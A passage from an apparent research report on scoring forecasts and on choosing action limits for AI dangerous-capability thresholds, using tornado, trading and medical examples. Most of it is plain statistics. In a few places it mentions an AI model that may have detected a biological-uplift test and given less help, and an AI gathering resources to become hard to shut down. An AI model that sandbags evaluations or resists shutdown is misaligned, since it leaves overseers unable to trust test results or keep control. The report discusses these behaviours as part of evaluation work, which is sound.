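The second row comes from Stephenson's *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (2000). He imagined Finley tossing a coin before each tornado announcement and issuing it only if the coin came up heads. This randomly removes half the warnings, and half the hits with them, yet the percentage of correct forecasts goes up.

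Gilbert's remedy was to leave out the easy cases, in which no tornado was forecast or seen. He divided the 28 hits by the remaining 123 cases, which gives 0.228. He then removed the hits expected by luck. A forecaster who made 100 tornado forecasts at random would get 1.8 hits on average, and subtracting 1.8 from both the 28 and the 123 gives a score of 0.216.

The philosopher and logician C. S. Peirce answered in *Science* later that year, in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. His score, the fifth column of the table, is the share of tornadoes the forecaster caught minus the share of quiet cases in which the forecaster raised a false alarm. For Finley that is 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.523. Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some of the predictions and a random guesser the rest, and 0.523 is the share made by the infallible forecaster.

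Peirce's score has an implicit cost ratio that depends on how common the event is in the sample. For the 1884 tornado data, one minus the score equals misses/51 + false alarms/2,752. Multiplying by 2,752 gives about 54 × misses + false alarms, which is decision loss with a cost ratio of 54. That ratio reflects how rare tornadoes were, not how much damage they did. If they had been ten times as common, the ratio would have been about 4.5. If an evaluator used the score for AI models, the mix of models in the sample would determine how heavily a missed crossing counted relative to a false alarm.

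Some people at the time wanted costs stated outright. Peirce added an expression for the average profit per prediction, which Murphy thinks may be the first mathematical treatment of what a weather forecast is worth. In 1890 Nichols wrote that "the proper test of the service is its value to the community", and compared the gains from following official rain forecasts with those from following popular weather lore. An AI evaluator likewise needs to compare the gains from acting on a test with those from what the developer would have done without it.

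Finley's data also had a problem that AI evaluators will recognize: some of his false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported. He had over 800 reporting stations but said they were too few to cover the districts. The break-even cost ratio depends only on his 100 announcements. If 20 of the 72 false alarms were real tornadoes, the ratio falls from 2.6 to 1.1.

### Forecasts that people trade on

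Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, asked why firms that care only about profit pay for professional forecasts when the usual error statistics often indicate that a naive model would do about as well. They measured the profits that forecasts could earn and found only very weak relationships between those profits and the error statistics. According to the summary of their study in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts* (Dorfman and McIntosh, 1997), root mean squared error had no significant correlation with profit for forecasts of US Treasury bill rates, and the correlation was often positive, with larger errors accompanying larger profits. Directional accuracy did correlate significantly with profit. Earlier studies of money-supply and federal-funds-rate forecasts had also found profit unrelated to the size of the errors.

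Moosa and Vaz (2015) found a similar result in currency trading. In *Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading*, they fitted three forecasting methods to 45 currency pairs and found that profitability correlated more strongly with directional accuracy than with the size of the errors.

The reason is in the decision. Suppose a price stands at 100. A trader whose forecast is 101 buys one contract, and so does a trader whose forecast is 130. Both then earn the same amount:

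profit = d × (new price − last price) − trading costs, where d is +1 if the forecast is above the last price and −1 if it is below.

The forecast enters only through d. In the previous section's terms, the trader's threshold is the last value, the same one directional accuracy uses. The Economics Network's *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits* gives an extreme example in which a series rises by 0.5 every period. One forecaster always predicts a fall of 0.5 and is off by 1. The other always predicts a rise of 100.5 and is off by 100, but is the only one to make money. This holds for a trader who always deals in one contract. A trader who stakes more when the forecast rise is larger would need theforecast to get the size right as well.

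Even for the one-contract trader, directional accuracy ignores the size of each move. A trader who is right about nine moves of 1 point and wrong about one move of 20 points has a directional accuracy of 90% and a loss of 11 points. Dorfman and McIntosh used real prices of corn and soybean futures to simulate thousands of years of daily trading at each level of directional accuracy. With 1988 prices and a trader who hardly minded risk, forecasts that were right on 55% of days were worth about −$1,700 a year for corn and +$6,400 for soybeans. Soybean contracts offered much larger gains that year, enough to cover the cost of trading. Moosa and Vaz argue that predicting the direction correctly is neither necessary nor sufficient for a profitable trade. A trader who borrows at 5% to buy a currency that pays 2% can correctly predict a 1% rise in the currency and still lose money.

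Measuring the profit itself, or whatever else the user wants, is therefore safer than looking for a statistic that usually correlates with it. Dorfman and McIntosh tried this with three sources of quarterly pig-price forecasts: an economic model, a time-series model and a pair of university experts. Each quarter they traded one contract on the advice of whichever source had the best record over the past year. Choosing the source with the lowest squared error earned an average of $341 a quarter. Choosing the one with the highest past profit earned $669, and also allowing for risk earned $911 under the best of eight settings.

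Those figures come from 64 quarters, and quarterly profits had a standard deviation of $2,000 to $2,200. If the quarters were independent, each average has a standard error of roughly $260, so the order of the three could depend a good deal on luck. Choosing the best of eight settings also makes the approach look somewhat better than it is. The finding agrees with Leitch and Tanner's, but it is weak evidence on its own.

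Granger and Pesaran (2000), in *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy*, made the general case for tying forecast evaluation to decisions. They worked with two possible states of the world and two actions, the same structure as a capability threshold with one set of safeguards. They noted that meteorologists had long used this approach, while standard textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mentioned it. They also connected the meteorologists' Kuipers score, a later name for Peirce's score, with the tests financial economists use to see whether an investor can time the market.

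Electricity trading shows how closely a metric may need to match the decision it is used for. Serafin and Uniejewski (2024), in *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions*, simulated a battery owner who buys power in the hour with the lowest forecast price and sells in the hour with the highest. The owner had nine forecasting methods, each giving a range of possible prices for every hour in the German market. For each metric, the owner set the next day's buying and selling prices using the method that had scored best on that metric over the previous 30 days.

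The usual metric here is pinball loss, which penalises over- and underestimates of a quantile unequally, like the weighted absolute error of the previous section. At almost all settings, however, the best guide to profit per unit of electricity was a simple count of the days on which both orders would have gone through. Pinball loss did best when averaged over all 24 hours and all quantiles, rather than over only the two hours of trading. The broader average may have done better because it was less noisy, since thirty days of two prices each is a small sample.

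### Testing for directional skill

A forecaster can get many directions right simply because most changes go the same way. Economists usually check for this with a test that Pesaran and Timmermann published in 1992. Let P be the share of directions that the forecaster got right, a the share of actual changes that were rises, and b the share of forecasts that predicted a rise. If forecasts and outcomes had nothing to do with each other, the expected share of correct directions would be

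P* = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

The test divides the difference by its estimated standard error:

S = (P − P*) / √(V − V*),

where V = P*(1 − P*)/n for n forecasts, and V* allows for the fact that a and b are themselves estimates:

V* = [(2a − 1)² b(1 − b) + (2b − 1)² a(1 − a)]/n + 4ab(1 − a)(1 − b)/n².

If a forecaster has no skill, S follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so it would exceed 1.64 by luck about 5% of the time. The Economics Network supplies two artificial sets of 100 forecasts to show how much S and mean squared error can disagree. The first set has a mean squared error of 11 and an S of 0.75, so there is no good evidence that it predicts direction. The second has a mean squared error of 44,558 and an S of 10.05.

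Finley would pass this test easily. If a tornado counts as "up", random guesses with his frequencies would have been right 94.7% of the time. He was right 96.6% of the time, which gives an S of about 20. But passing shows only that his forecasts were related to the tornadoes. A farmer with a cost ratio of 2 would still have done better to ignore them.

The test is unreliable in small samples. Method B in the previous section got all six directions right, five rises and one fall, and the formula gives it an S of 2.7. That value overstates the evidence, because a forecaster who knew there would be exactly one fall and guessed where would have had a 1 in 6 chance of the same perfect record. Sitthiyot and Holasut (2023), in *A simple method for joint evaluation of skill in directional forecasts*, list the assumptions behind such tests, including ones about the counts expected in each cell of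 the table, and prefer a skill score that needs fewer. On their score, a forecaster who always says "up" gets zero.

### A ranking that reverses

In the trading studies, average error was mostly a poor guide to value. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found a stronger disagreement, with two respectable metrics ranking the same language models in roughly opposite orders as forecasters. The researchers had computer players play a strategy game, paused each game partway through, and gave the language models a written report on the state of the game world. The models then answered questions about what would happen later in the game.

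Some questions had yes-or-no answers, such as whether the Romans' treasury would be larger at turn 180 than at turn 60, and the researchers graded these with the Brier score. Others asked for a range of values for the same quantity, and they graded these with the CRPS. They ranked the language models by general capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. More capable models tended to do better on the yes-or-no questions, with a rank correlation of +0.45, where +1 means a more capable model always forecast better and −1 means it always forecast worse. On the ranges, the correlation was +0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest.

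That might be because the questions differed, so the researchers also converted the ranges into yes-or-no probabilities. For the four quantities in the game that often declined, the correlation at the longest horizon was +0.50 with the Brier score and −0.50 with the CRPS, even though the forecasts were identical.

The more capable models spotted accelerating growth sooner and raised the top of their forecast ranges to follow it, so the top was far too high when growth ended. This error barely affects the Brier score at one cutoff, which treats a forecast slightly above the cutoff the same as one a thousand times above it. The CRPS captures the error because it covers every threshold in between. The reversal didn't appear on artificial series that grew in a straight line before dropping, where the more capable models did better on the CRPS too.

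The pattern also appeared in US measles records from 1928 to 1962, which the researchers had not selected for dramatic reversals. The correlation on the CRPS went from +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.41 at twenty weeks, while the Brier score stayed flat. The researchers had chosen their COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because the trend was known to have broken, so those results can't show how common the problem is. Influenza showed no reversal. Telling the language models which country the COVID-19 cases came from made the more capable ones better again, but the same kind of hint had no effect on the hyperinflation forecasts.

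Merrill and colleagues conclude that evaluations should not rely on a single conventional cutoff. That seems right for a capability threshold when the cutoff is merely convenient, since a forecaster can be good at predicting whether a score will rise and bad at predicting whether it will reach a distant dangerous level. It is less clear that choosing by CRPS would lead to the right forecaster. The capable models tended to forecast too high, which leads to false alarms at a capability threshold, and the CRPS weights an overestimate as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. An evaluator with a cost ratio of 10 might therefore prefer a forecaster with a poor CRPS ranking, and would have to compute the decision loss at the actual threshold to find out.

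### Why "up" says little about an AI model

Frontier AI models mostly improve, and some ways of choosing the data guarantee it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) counts a company's model as frontier only if it scores higher than every model the company released before. Scores in such a series always rise, so a forecaster who always predicts an increase has a directional accuracy of 100%, and the Pesaran-Timmermann statistic is undefined because it becomes zero divided by zero.

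A correct prediction of "up" is also not enough to determine whether a score will cross a fixed threshold. If the last model scored 20 and the threshold is 50, "up" is correct whether the next model scores 21 or 95, but only 95 calls for new safeguards. Requiring precision can also change how skilled a forecaster looks. Sitthiyot and Holasut examined growth and inflation forecasts by three Thai institutions from 2001 to 2021. All three had some skill at predicting direction, but when the outcome also had to fall within half a percentage point of the forecast, they were at best a little better than guesswork.

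Some measures of dangerous capability go down, so a forecaster can't assume the direction will always be up. Anthropic has tested how much its models help people plan work relevant to biological weapons. According to Anterola and colleagues, plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those written without it, and plans written with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so the fall could be noise, or the model may have detected the test and given less help. Anthropic had set its warning signal at 2, so what mattered for Opus 4.5 was that it fell 0.03 short. A correct forecast that the score would rise would not have helped predict whether it would reach 2.

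Directional accuracy would suit a rule that compares a new model with the previous one. Suppose a developer reuses the last model's safety assessment unless the new model is more capable. The last model's score is then the threshold, just as the last price is for a trader, and wrongly predicting "no better" means skipping an assessment that the rule requires. Even then, the developer would want to count wrong predictions of "better" and "no better" separately.

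### Thresholds on the pace of progress

Direction is most likely to matter for thresholds that concern change itself. Anthropic's threshold for automated research can depend on whether the pace of progress doubles (see the first section). In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI set a threshold at a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. In September 2025, Google DeepMind worded its threshold in terms of progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

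In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues proposed a common minimum for all three companies: an AI model causes progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index. If C is a model's score and t its release date, the pace between a new frontier model and an earlier one from the same company is

pace = (C_new − C_old) / (t_new − t_old),

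and the company has crossed the threshold if this is at least five times the baseline pace and the two releases are at least three months apart. The baseline has to come from a fixed period. If it kept moving, steady acceleration would raise it along with the current pace, and the ratio might never reach five.

They tried the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the index in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 on it 134 days earlier, so the pace was 43.6 points a year. Two older Claude models gave a baseline pace of 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the two paces is 2.66, so Mythos Preview did not cross the rule's threshold.

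A forecaster who had predicted only that progress would speed up would have been right, but that prediction is compatible with either verdict. The ratio of 2.66 is above two and below five, and it doesn't by itself establish that Anthropic's threshold was crossed, because that threshold has further conditions. In terms of scores, a fivefold pace over 134 days would have required a rise from 145 to 175, and a doubled pace would have required a rise to 157. So at any given date, a threshold on the pace of progress is a threshold on the score, and the evaluator again needs to know which side of it the model is on.

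The size of the change is also harder to measure than a single score, because it depends on the baseline and on two scores, each with its own error. Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a published chart, which adds some imprecision. If each score is typically off by 2 points, independently, the difference between them is typically off by 2.8, which moves the ratio by about 0.5 over 134 days. Comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 instead, which was released only 61 days earlier, gives a ratio of 3.29, and the same errors move it by about 1. A three-month minimum therefore reduces the effect of noise as well as ruling out brief spurts.

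Duration also matters because a smaller speedup can produce more extra progress if it lasts longer. The proposal treats a fivefold pace for three months as equivalent to a doubled pace for a year, because each yields twelve months of progress beyond the trend (15 months of progress in 3 months, or 24 in 12). A company that kept up Mythos Preview's ratio of 2.66 for a year would gain about twenty extra months but never cross the fivefold line. If it relied on that threshold alone, those gains would trigger nothing, though Anterola and colleagues intend the threshold as a floor and leave companies free to set stricter ones.

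## How should a missed crossing be weighed against a false alarm?

The earlier examples treated a missed crossing as 10 times as bad as a false alarm, but only for illustration. In a real decision, the evaluator needs some basis for this ratio because it determines how likely a crossing must be before the developer should act.

### The action probability

Let r be the cost ratio, and count costs in units of one false alarm. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a probability p that the AI model is above the threshold. If the developer tightens its safeguards, the expected cost is 1 − p, the chance that it didn't need to. If it does nothing, the expected cost is r × p. Acting is cheaper when

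rp > 1 − p, which is the same as p > 1/(1 + r).

The right-hand side is the action probability, which is 50% at a cost ratio of 1, about 9% at 10 and about 1% at 100. Other fields use the same formula. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses it to decide whether a donated kidney should stay in the normal allocation order. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) uses it to decide whether a factory should approve a production process.

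The rule depends on an accurate probability. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a medical example with a cost ratio of 2, which means doctors should act at a probability of one in three. An overconfident method triples the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and reports 23% for patients whose real risk is 40%. Those patients fall below the one-in-three threshold, and the doctor gains nothing by using the cost-based rule instead of the usual 50%. The same distortion would turn a 15% chance of a crossing into about 0.5%, and even an evaluator with a cost ratio of 100 would then clear the model.

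### From a probability to a score

Evaluators usually have a score rather than a probability. Suppose the threshold is 50 and the measured score has a standard error of 3 points, with errors that follow a bell curve centred on zero. Suppose also that the evaluator had no reason beforehand to expect one true score rather than another. Then

probability of a crossing = Φ((measured score − 50)/3),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. At a cost ratio of 10, this probability reaches 1/11 when the measured score is 1.34 standard errors below the threshold, so the action limit is about 46.

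| Cost ratio | Action probability | Action limit | Chance of a false alarm if the true score is 47 | Chance of a missed crossing if the true score is 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.0 | 16% | 25% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 46.0 | 63% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 43.0 | 91% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 40.7 | 98% | 0.01% |

Raising the ratio from 10 to 100 moves the limit by only 3 points, so a rough idea of the ratio is enough for many decisions. A more precise test also helps, since halving the standard error at a ratio of 10 raises the limit from 46 to 48.

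The extra false alarms come mostly from models just below the threshold. At a ratio of 100, a model with a true score of 47 sets off an alarm 91% of the time, compared with 16% for a model with a true score of 40. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) finds the same pattern in manufacturing, where a higher cost ratio leads to more good processes being rejected, especially those close to the threshold.

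These limits assume that the test is unbiased, but weak elicitation can easily bias it. They also depend on the tails of the bell curve, especially at high ratios. If the evaluator had estimated the standard error from just five runs, the correct curve would have fatter tails. The limit would drop from 46.0 to 45.2 at a ratio of 10, and from 43.0 to 38.7 at a ratio of 100.

The assumption of no prior expectation can matter even more. Suppose the evaluator does have an opinion before the test. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the test result is for a model above the threshold than for one below it. The evaluator should act when

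likelihood ratio > (prior chance of being below / prior chance of being above) / r.

*Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection under Scale Mixtures of Skew-Normal* (2026) works through an antibody test for a disease that 10% of people have, counting a false alarm as three times as bad as a miss. A positive verdict then requires a likelihood ratio of at least 27. A cutoff chosen to maximise the Youden index, another name for Peirce's score, takes no account of how rare the disease is or how bad each error is. Its expected loss was 0.132, against 0.049 for the best cutoff.

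With the same 10% prior and a missed crossing ten times as bad as a false alarm, the required likelihood ratio is only 0.9, so the developer should act even on a result slightly more typical of a safe model than of one that has crossed the threshold. Whenever the prior chance of a crossing is higher than the action probability, the developer should act by default and needs evidence from the test to justify not acting. OpenAI followed this pattern with Astra, taking precautions because it could not rule out the Critical level.

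A strong prior expectation of a low score can cancel the safety margin. Suppose we expect, based on earlier models, a true score of about 35, give or take 5 points. At a cost ratio of 10, including that prior raises the action limit from 46 to 50.7, so a measured score of 50.5 would not trigger action. If we expected 55, the limit would fall to 43.5. A developer that wants to release a model can always find reasons to expect a low score, so it should fix the prior before it sees the result. It should also doubt the prior if the result is surprising. With an expectation of 35, for example, a measured score of 51 or more would occur only about 3 times in 1,000.

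### Comparing methods when nobody knows the ratio

Weather forecasters usually describe this trade-off with the cost-loss model. A fruit grower can pay C to protect a crop from frost, or do nothing and lose L if frost comes. Protection is worthwhile when the probability of frost, p, is above C/L. A false alarm costs the grower C, and a missed frost costs L − C more than protection would have, so the cost ratio is (L − C)/C. If protection costs 1 and the crop is worth 11, the ratio is 10 and the action probability is 1 in 11, as before. Loveday and colleagues explain that the penalties in a Murphy diagram are proportional to such losses. The diagram therefore compares forecasts for growers with every value of C/L.

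Medical researchers make a similar comparison, called decision curve analysis, with a quantity named net benefit. If a doctor would accept up to r unnecessary treatments to catch one more sick patient, each false alarm cancels 1/r of a correct alarm:

net benefit = (correct alarms − false alarms / r) / number of cases.

Never acting has a net benefit of zero. At any given ratio, net benefit ranks methods in the same order as decision loss, because the number of correct alarms is the number of real crossings minus the number missed. Plotting net benefit over a range of ratios shows which method is best for people who use different ratios.

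Suppose two tests, X and Y, each classify 100 AI models, 10 of which are above the threshold. The last three columns show net benefit per 100 models.

| | Correct alarms | False alarms | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 20 | Ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test X | 9 | 27 | 6.30 | **7.65** | 8.73 |
| Test Y | 7 | 5 | **6.50** | 6.75 | 6.95 |
| Always act | 10 | 90 | 1.00 | 5.50 | **9.10** |
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

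Test Y is best for ratios between about 0.7 and 11, and test X for ratios between 11 and 63. Two people who put the ratio at 20 and at 50 should therefore both choose test X. Above 63, it is better to always act without testing, since even test X misses one dangerous model in ten. If the tests reported scores or probabilities, the evaluator would also adjust the cutoff for acting as the ratio changed, which would change the number of alarms.

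Researchers should set the range of ratios before anyone sees the results, or they could pick the ratios at which a favoured method wins. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* fixed seven ratios in advance, from 0.1 to 9.

### Where the costs could come from

The cost-loss model also shows what an evaluator would have to estimate. Let H be the expected harm from a model above the threshold under ordinary safeguards, e the share of that harm that the stricter safeguards would prevent, and C the cost of applying them, including delay and restricted use. The developer should act when p × e × H is more than C, which gives

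r = eH/C − 1.

A dangerous capability does not by itself imply a high cost ratio, because the ratio also depends on how much of the harm the safeguards prevent. If the harm is a hundred times the cost of the safeguards and they prevent all of it, the ratio is 99. If they prevent 11% of it, the ratio is 10. If they prevent 1%, the ratio is zero, and the developer needs a different response, such as not releasing the model.

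For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues estimate H by multiplying the number of attempted attacks a year by their chance of success and the harm from each success, then subtracting the harm that would occur without AI. They start from an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide. For public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, they get $67.9 billion of extra harm a year, about 73% of it from phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware rather than sophisticated intrusions. They present the total as an illustration because they chose most of the inputs themselves. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to give a number.

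They also calculate that safeguards would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows to bring the extra harm below $1 billion a year, and they do not claim that any existing safeguards do so. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) suggests how a developer could estimate the actual reduction. Testers try to get around the safeguards and record how long it takes. The developer combines those times with an estimate of how long would-be attackers are willing to spend. If the safeguards turn a six-month project into a two-year one, they stop attackers who would have spent six months on it but not two years.

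Neither method estimates C, which would have to include the developer's lost revenue and staff time, the benefits users miss, and any advantage lost to less careful competitors. As an illustration, suppose stricter safeguards cost $1 billion a year and prevent half of the $67.9 billion. The cost ratio is then about 33. But the 90% confidence interval for worldwide cybercrime damage runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which alone puts the ratio anywhere from 6 to 67. In the earlier example with a standard error of 3, the action limit would lie between 43.5 and 46.9. That range is usable, but a tenfold error in C would widen it a lot.

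*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to estimate the harm. It uses nine Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. Each network describes one kind of attack, such as ransomware against a small company. An AI model's score on hacking tests affects the estimates of how many attackers there are, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for one network. For the other eight, the researchers used a language model playing five different experts.

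On the one network that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts'. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts often gave much lower estimates. The human experts' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk could be more than ten times those of the simulated experts. In two of the nine networks, the AI models of late 2025 appeared to reduce risk, which Murray and colleagues attribute partly to the simulated experts giving ranges that were too narrow. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but argue that publishing them lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

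Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also favour Bayesian networks in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They object that companies' cyber-risk thresholds are yes-or-no cutoffs with no stated probabilities, which makes them hard to revise as evidence comes in. A network can combine test results, incident data and expert opinion, and can work without a history of catastrophes. But it needs constant maintenance, and its inputs may be biased. For example, security companies may exaggerate the threat of phishing because they sell protection against it.

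Jackson and colleagues argue that society must decide how much risk is intolerable and that statistics cannot settle the question. They point out that the people exposed to AI-enabled attacks do not control the companies that create the risk. This affects the cost ratio. If the preventable harm is a hundred times the cost of the safeguards, the ratio for everyone together is 99, but a developer that bears the full cost of the safeguards and only a tenth of the harm would calculate a ratio of 9.

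### Which error should come first?

Even without reliable figures, an evaluator has to decide which mistake to guard against more. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that experiments on whether AI helps people do harm should "invert the usual priorities of behavioral science". Behavioural scientists conventionally allow a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there and a 20% chance of missing a real one. Vaccaro and colleagues want at most a 5% chance of missing a dangerous effect, because overlooking a model that pushes an attacker past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm. They also want any claim of safety to rest on evidence that the effect is small, since an experiment may fail to find an effect just because it had too few participants.

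They argue for more caution than their error rates provide, because allowing 5% misses and 5% false alarms still treats the two errors alike. In the simplest case, the effect is either zero or just large enough to worry about, and measurement errors are normally distributed. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, equal error rates then minimise the expected loss only when the prior chance of a dangerous effect is 1 in 11. If that chance is 50%, the evaluator should lower the action limit until false alarms rise to 17% and misses fall to 1%.

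False alarms also do harm, which is the case against putting missed crossings first. A model that can find security holes can help defenders close them, so delaying it may leave people exposed to attacks it would have prevented. Anterola and colleagues leave this benefit out of their main estimate. Allowing for defences that stop half of the phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware lowers the estimate from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion.

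False alarms can also make people trust a test less. Test X above produces three false alarms for every correct one. If executives responded by ignoring a quarter of its warnings at random, they would act on about 7 of the 10 dangerous models, no more than with test Y, and there would still be four times as many false alarms. Test Y would then be the better choice at a ratio of 20.

Someone who puts missed crossings first can reply that most false alarms are reversible, because a pause ends when a better test clears the model, while a catastrophe can't be undone. This is a good argument for a high ratio when the response is two weeks of further testing, but a weaker one when it is a year of restricted release, so the developer could reasonably use a different ratio for each. An evaluator who acts at a probability of 9% should say so in advance. Ten in eleven alarms raised at that probability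 are expected to be false, and people who know this have less reason to lose faith in the test when an alarm turns out to be false.

A further objection is that invented ratios make a guess look like a calculation. Murray and colleagues advise against using their own figures for decisions, which supports this objection. But every action limit implies a ratio, even if the evaluator never states one. With a standard error of 3 and no prior expectation, acting at 50 implies a ratio of 1, and acting at 48 implies a ratio of about 3. An evaluator who sets the limit equal to the threshold in effect treats a missed crossing as no worse than a false alarm.

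The objection is still partly right, since a developer could choose a ratio that justifies the limit it already wants. A better approach is to calculate the ratio at which the decision would change. A measured score of 45 implies a 4.8% chance of a crossing, so the developer should act if a missed crossing is more than 20 times as bad as a false alarm. People can debate whether it is that much worse without agreeing on an exact ratio.

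### When harm grows past the threshold

Using a single ratio to weigh misses against false alarms treats every missed crossing as equally bad. But in the model that Anterola and colleagues use, expected harm rises in proportion to an attack's chance of success. They cite tests in which AI models attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Both rates are above the lowest threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose, but if nothing else differed, Mythos Preview's rate would mean three times the expected harm. Ten attempts give only rough estimates of these rates. For 2 in 10, the confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%.

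Harm may also grow faster than capability. An attacker has to get through every phase of an attack, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each phase. If an attack has five phases and AI raises the chance of passing each from 50% to 80%, the chance of completing the attack rises from 3% to 33%. The human experts consulted by Murray and colleagues estimated a higher risk with each harder task that an AI model could solve, although seeing the tasks side by side may have encouraged them to. The simulated experts often described narrow bottlenecks, after which the danger would jump.

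If harm grows with the overshoot, the loss should too. A simple version assigns a loss of 1 to a false alarm, since the safeguards cost the same whether the true score is 49 or 20, and b × (true score − 50) to a missed crossing. This can change which method ranks higher. Suppose one method misses three models with true scores of 51 each, another misses one with a true score of 80, and neither raises a false alarm. The second method has fewer misses, but the first has the lower loss because its total overshoot is 3 points, compared with 30 for the second.

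The action limit also changes. If b is 2, missing a model at 55 is as bad as ten false alarms. With a standard error of 3, the limit is 47.7, higher than the 46.0 for a fixed ratio of 10, because most misses near the threshold now count for little. If the standard error doubles to 6, the safety margin grows from 2.3 points to 6.5, whereas with a fixed ratio it would only double. An imprecise test is more dangerous under this loss because it can miss a model far above the threshold.

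Nobody knows the right value of b, and a single extreme case could dominate the total. A more practical way to get a similar effect is to set several thresholds, each with stricter safeguards than the last. Anterola and colleagues propose such a series for hacking, from assisted multi-step attacks, through finding vulnerabilities autonomously, to breaking into well-defended systems without human help. An evaluator who badly underestimates a model would then miss several crossings, each with its own penalty, while one who slightly underestimates it would usually miss at most one.

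## Which test score should be compared with the threshold?

A threshold only works if the AI model has a single score to compare with it. A dangerous-capability test usually consists of many tasks that the model attempts several times each, and an evaluator can combine the results into one score in several ways. The choice can affect whether a model falls above or below the threshold and which of two models looks more dangerous.

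Suppose a developer gives two AI models, P and Q, five hacking tasks, ordered from easiest (task 1) to hardest (task 5). Each percentage is a model's chance of succeeding at a task in one attempt.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 100% | 80% |
| Task 2 | 90% | 60% |
| Task 3 | 80% | 40% |
| Task 4 | 30% | 20% |
| Task 5 | 0% | 5% |
| **Average success rate** | **60%** | 41% |
| **Average chance of at least one success in 20 attempts** | 80% | **93%** |
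| **Hardest task it can complete** | Task 4 | **Task 5** |
| **Cost of one attempt** | $30 | $10 |
| **Expected cost per success on task 4** | $100 | **$50** |

If the developer sets the threshold at an average success rate of 50%, P triggers the safeguards and Q doesn't. The reverse happens if it allows 20 attempts at each task and sets the threshold at 90%. The result also depends on the mix of tasks. Five more tasks as easy as task 1 would raise Q's average from 41% to about 61%, past the 50% threshold, without any change in Q's abilities.

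### Repeated attempts

An attempt that succeeds with probability p fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Q succeeds at task 5 in 5% of attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 64% in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95^20) and 99.4% in 100.

This score suits threats where the attacker needs only one success and can recognise it. A hacker usually knows whether a break-in worked. But someone who asks an AI model for 20 versions of a laboratory procedure may not know which one is right. In that case, k is the number of versions they can try out, which may be far smaller than the number the model can write.

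The formula applies to the success rate on a single task, not an average over tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Putting an average of 50% into the formula gives 99.9% for ten attempts. But if GPT-5 can't do the third it always failed, it won't complete more than about two thirds of the tasks, however many attempts it gets.

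"At least one success" is also a noisy measure. Two evaluators who each let Q make 20 attempts at task 5 would disagree 46% of the time about whether it can solve the task. In an example protocol for testing autonomous abilities, METR warns that a developer could exploit such noise by rerunning a test until it gets the result it wants, and recommends averaging over attempts instead.

METR's other argument for averaging is that most tasks in its protocol are routine jobs that an AI model would have to string together by the dozen to gather resources and become hard to shut down. If a single failure ends the chain, a model that succeeds at each of 24 such jobs 90% of the time completes all of them only 8% of the time, and one that succeeds 10% of the time has practically no chance. A model that notices its failures and can try again needs much less reliability.

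METR accepts that a rise in success rate from 0% to 10% should count for more than one from 70% to 80%, and that building a bioweapon would need to be treated differently because one success in many attempts could be enough. For such tasks, it suggests giving the model about ten times the usual resources and letting it choose whether to use them on parallel attempts, retries or one long attempt. This seems closer to what a determined attacker would do than 20 identical runs, because the model can learn from its failures.

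### What a success costs

For many attackers the limit on k is money. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it takes 1/p attempts on average to get one success. At a cost of c per attempt,

expected cost per success = c / p.

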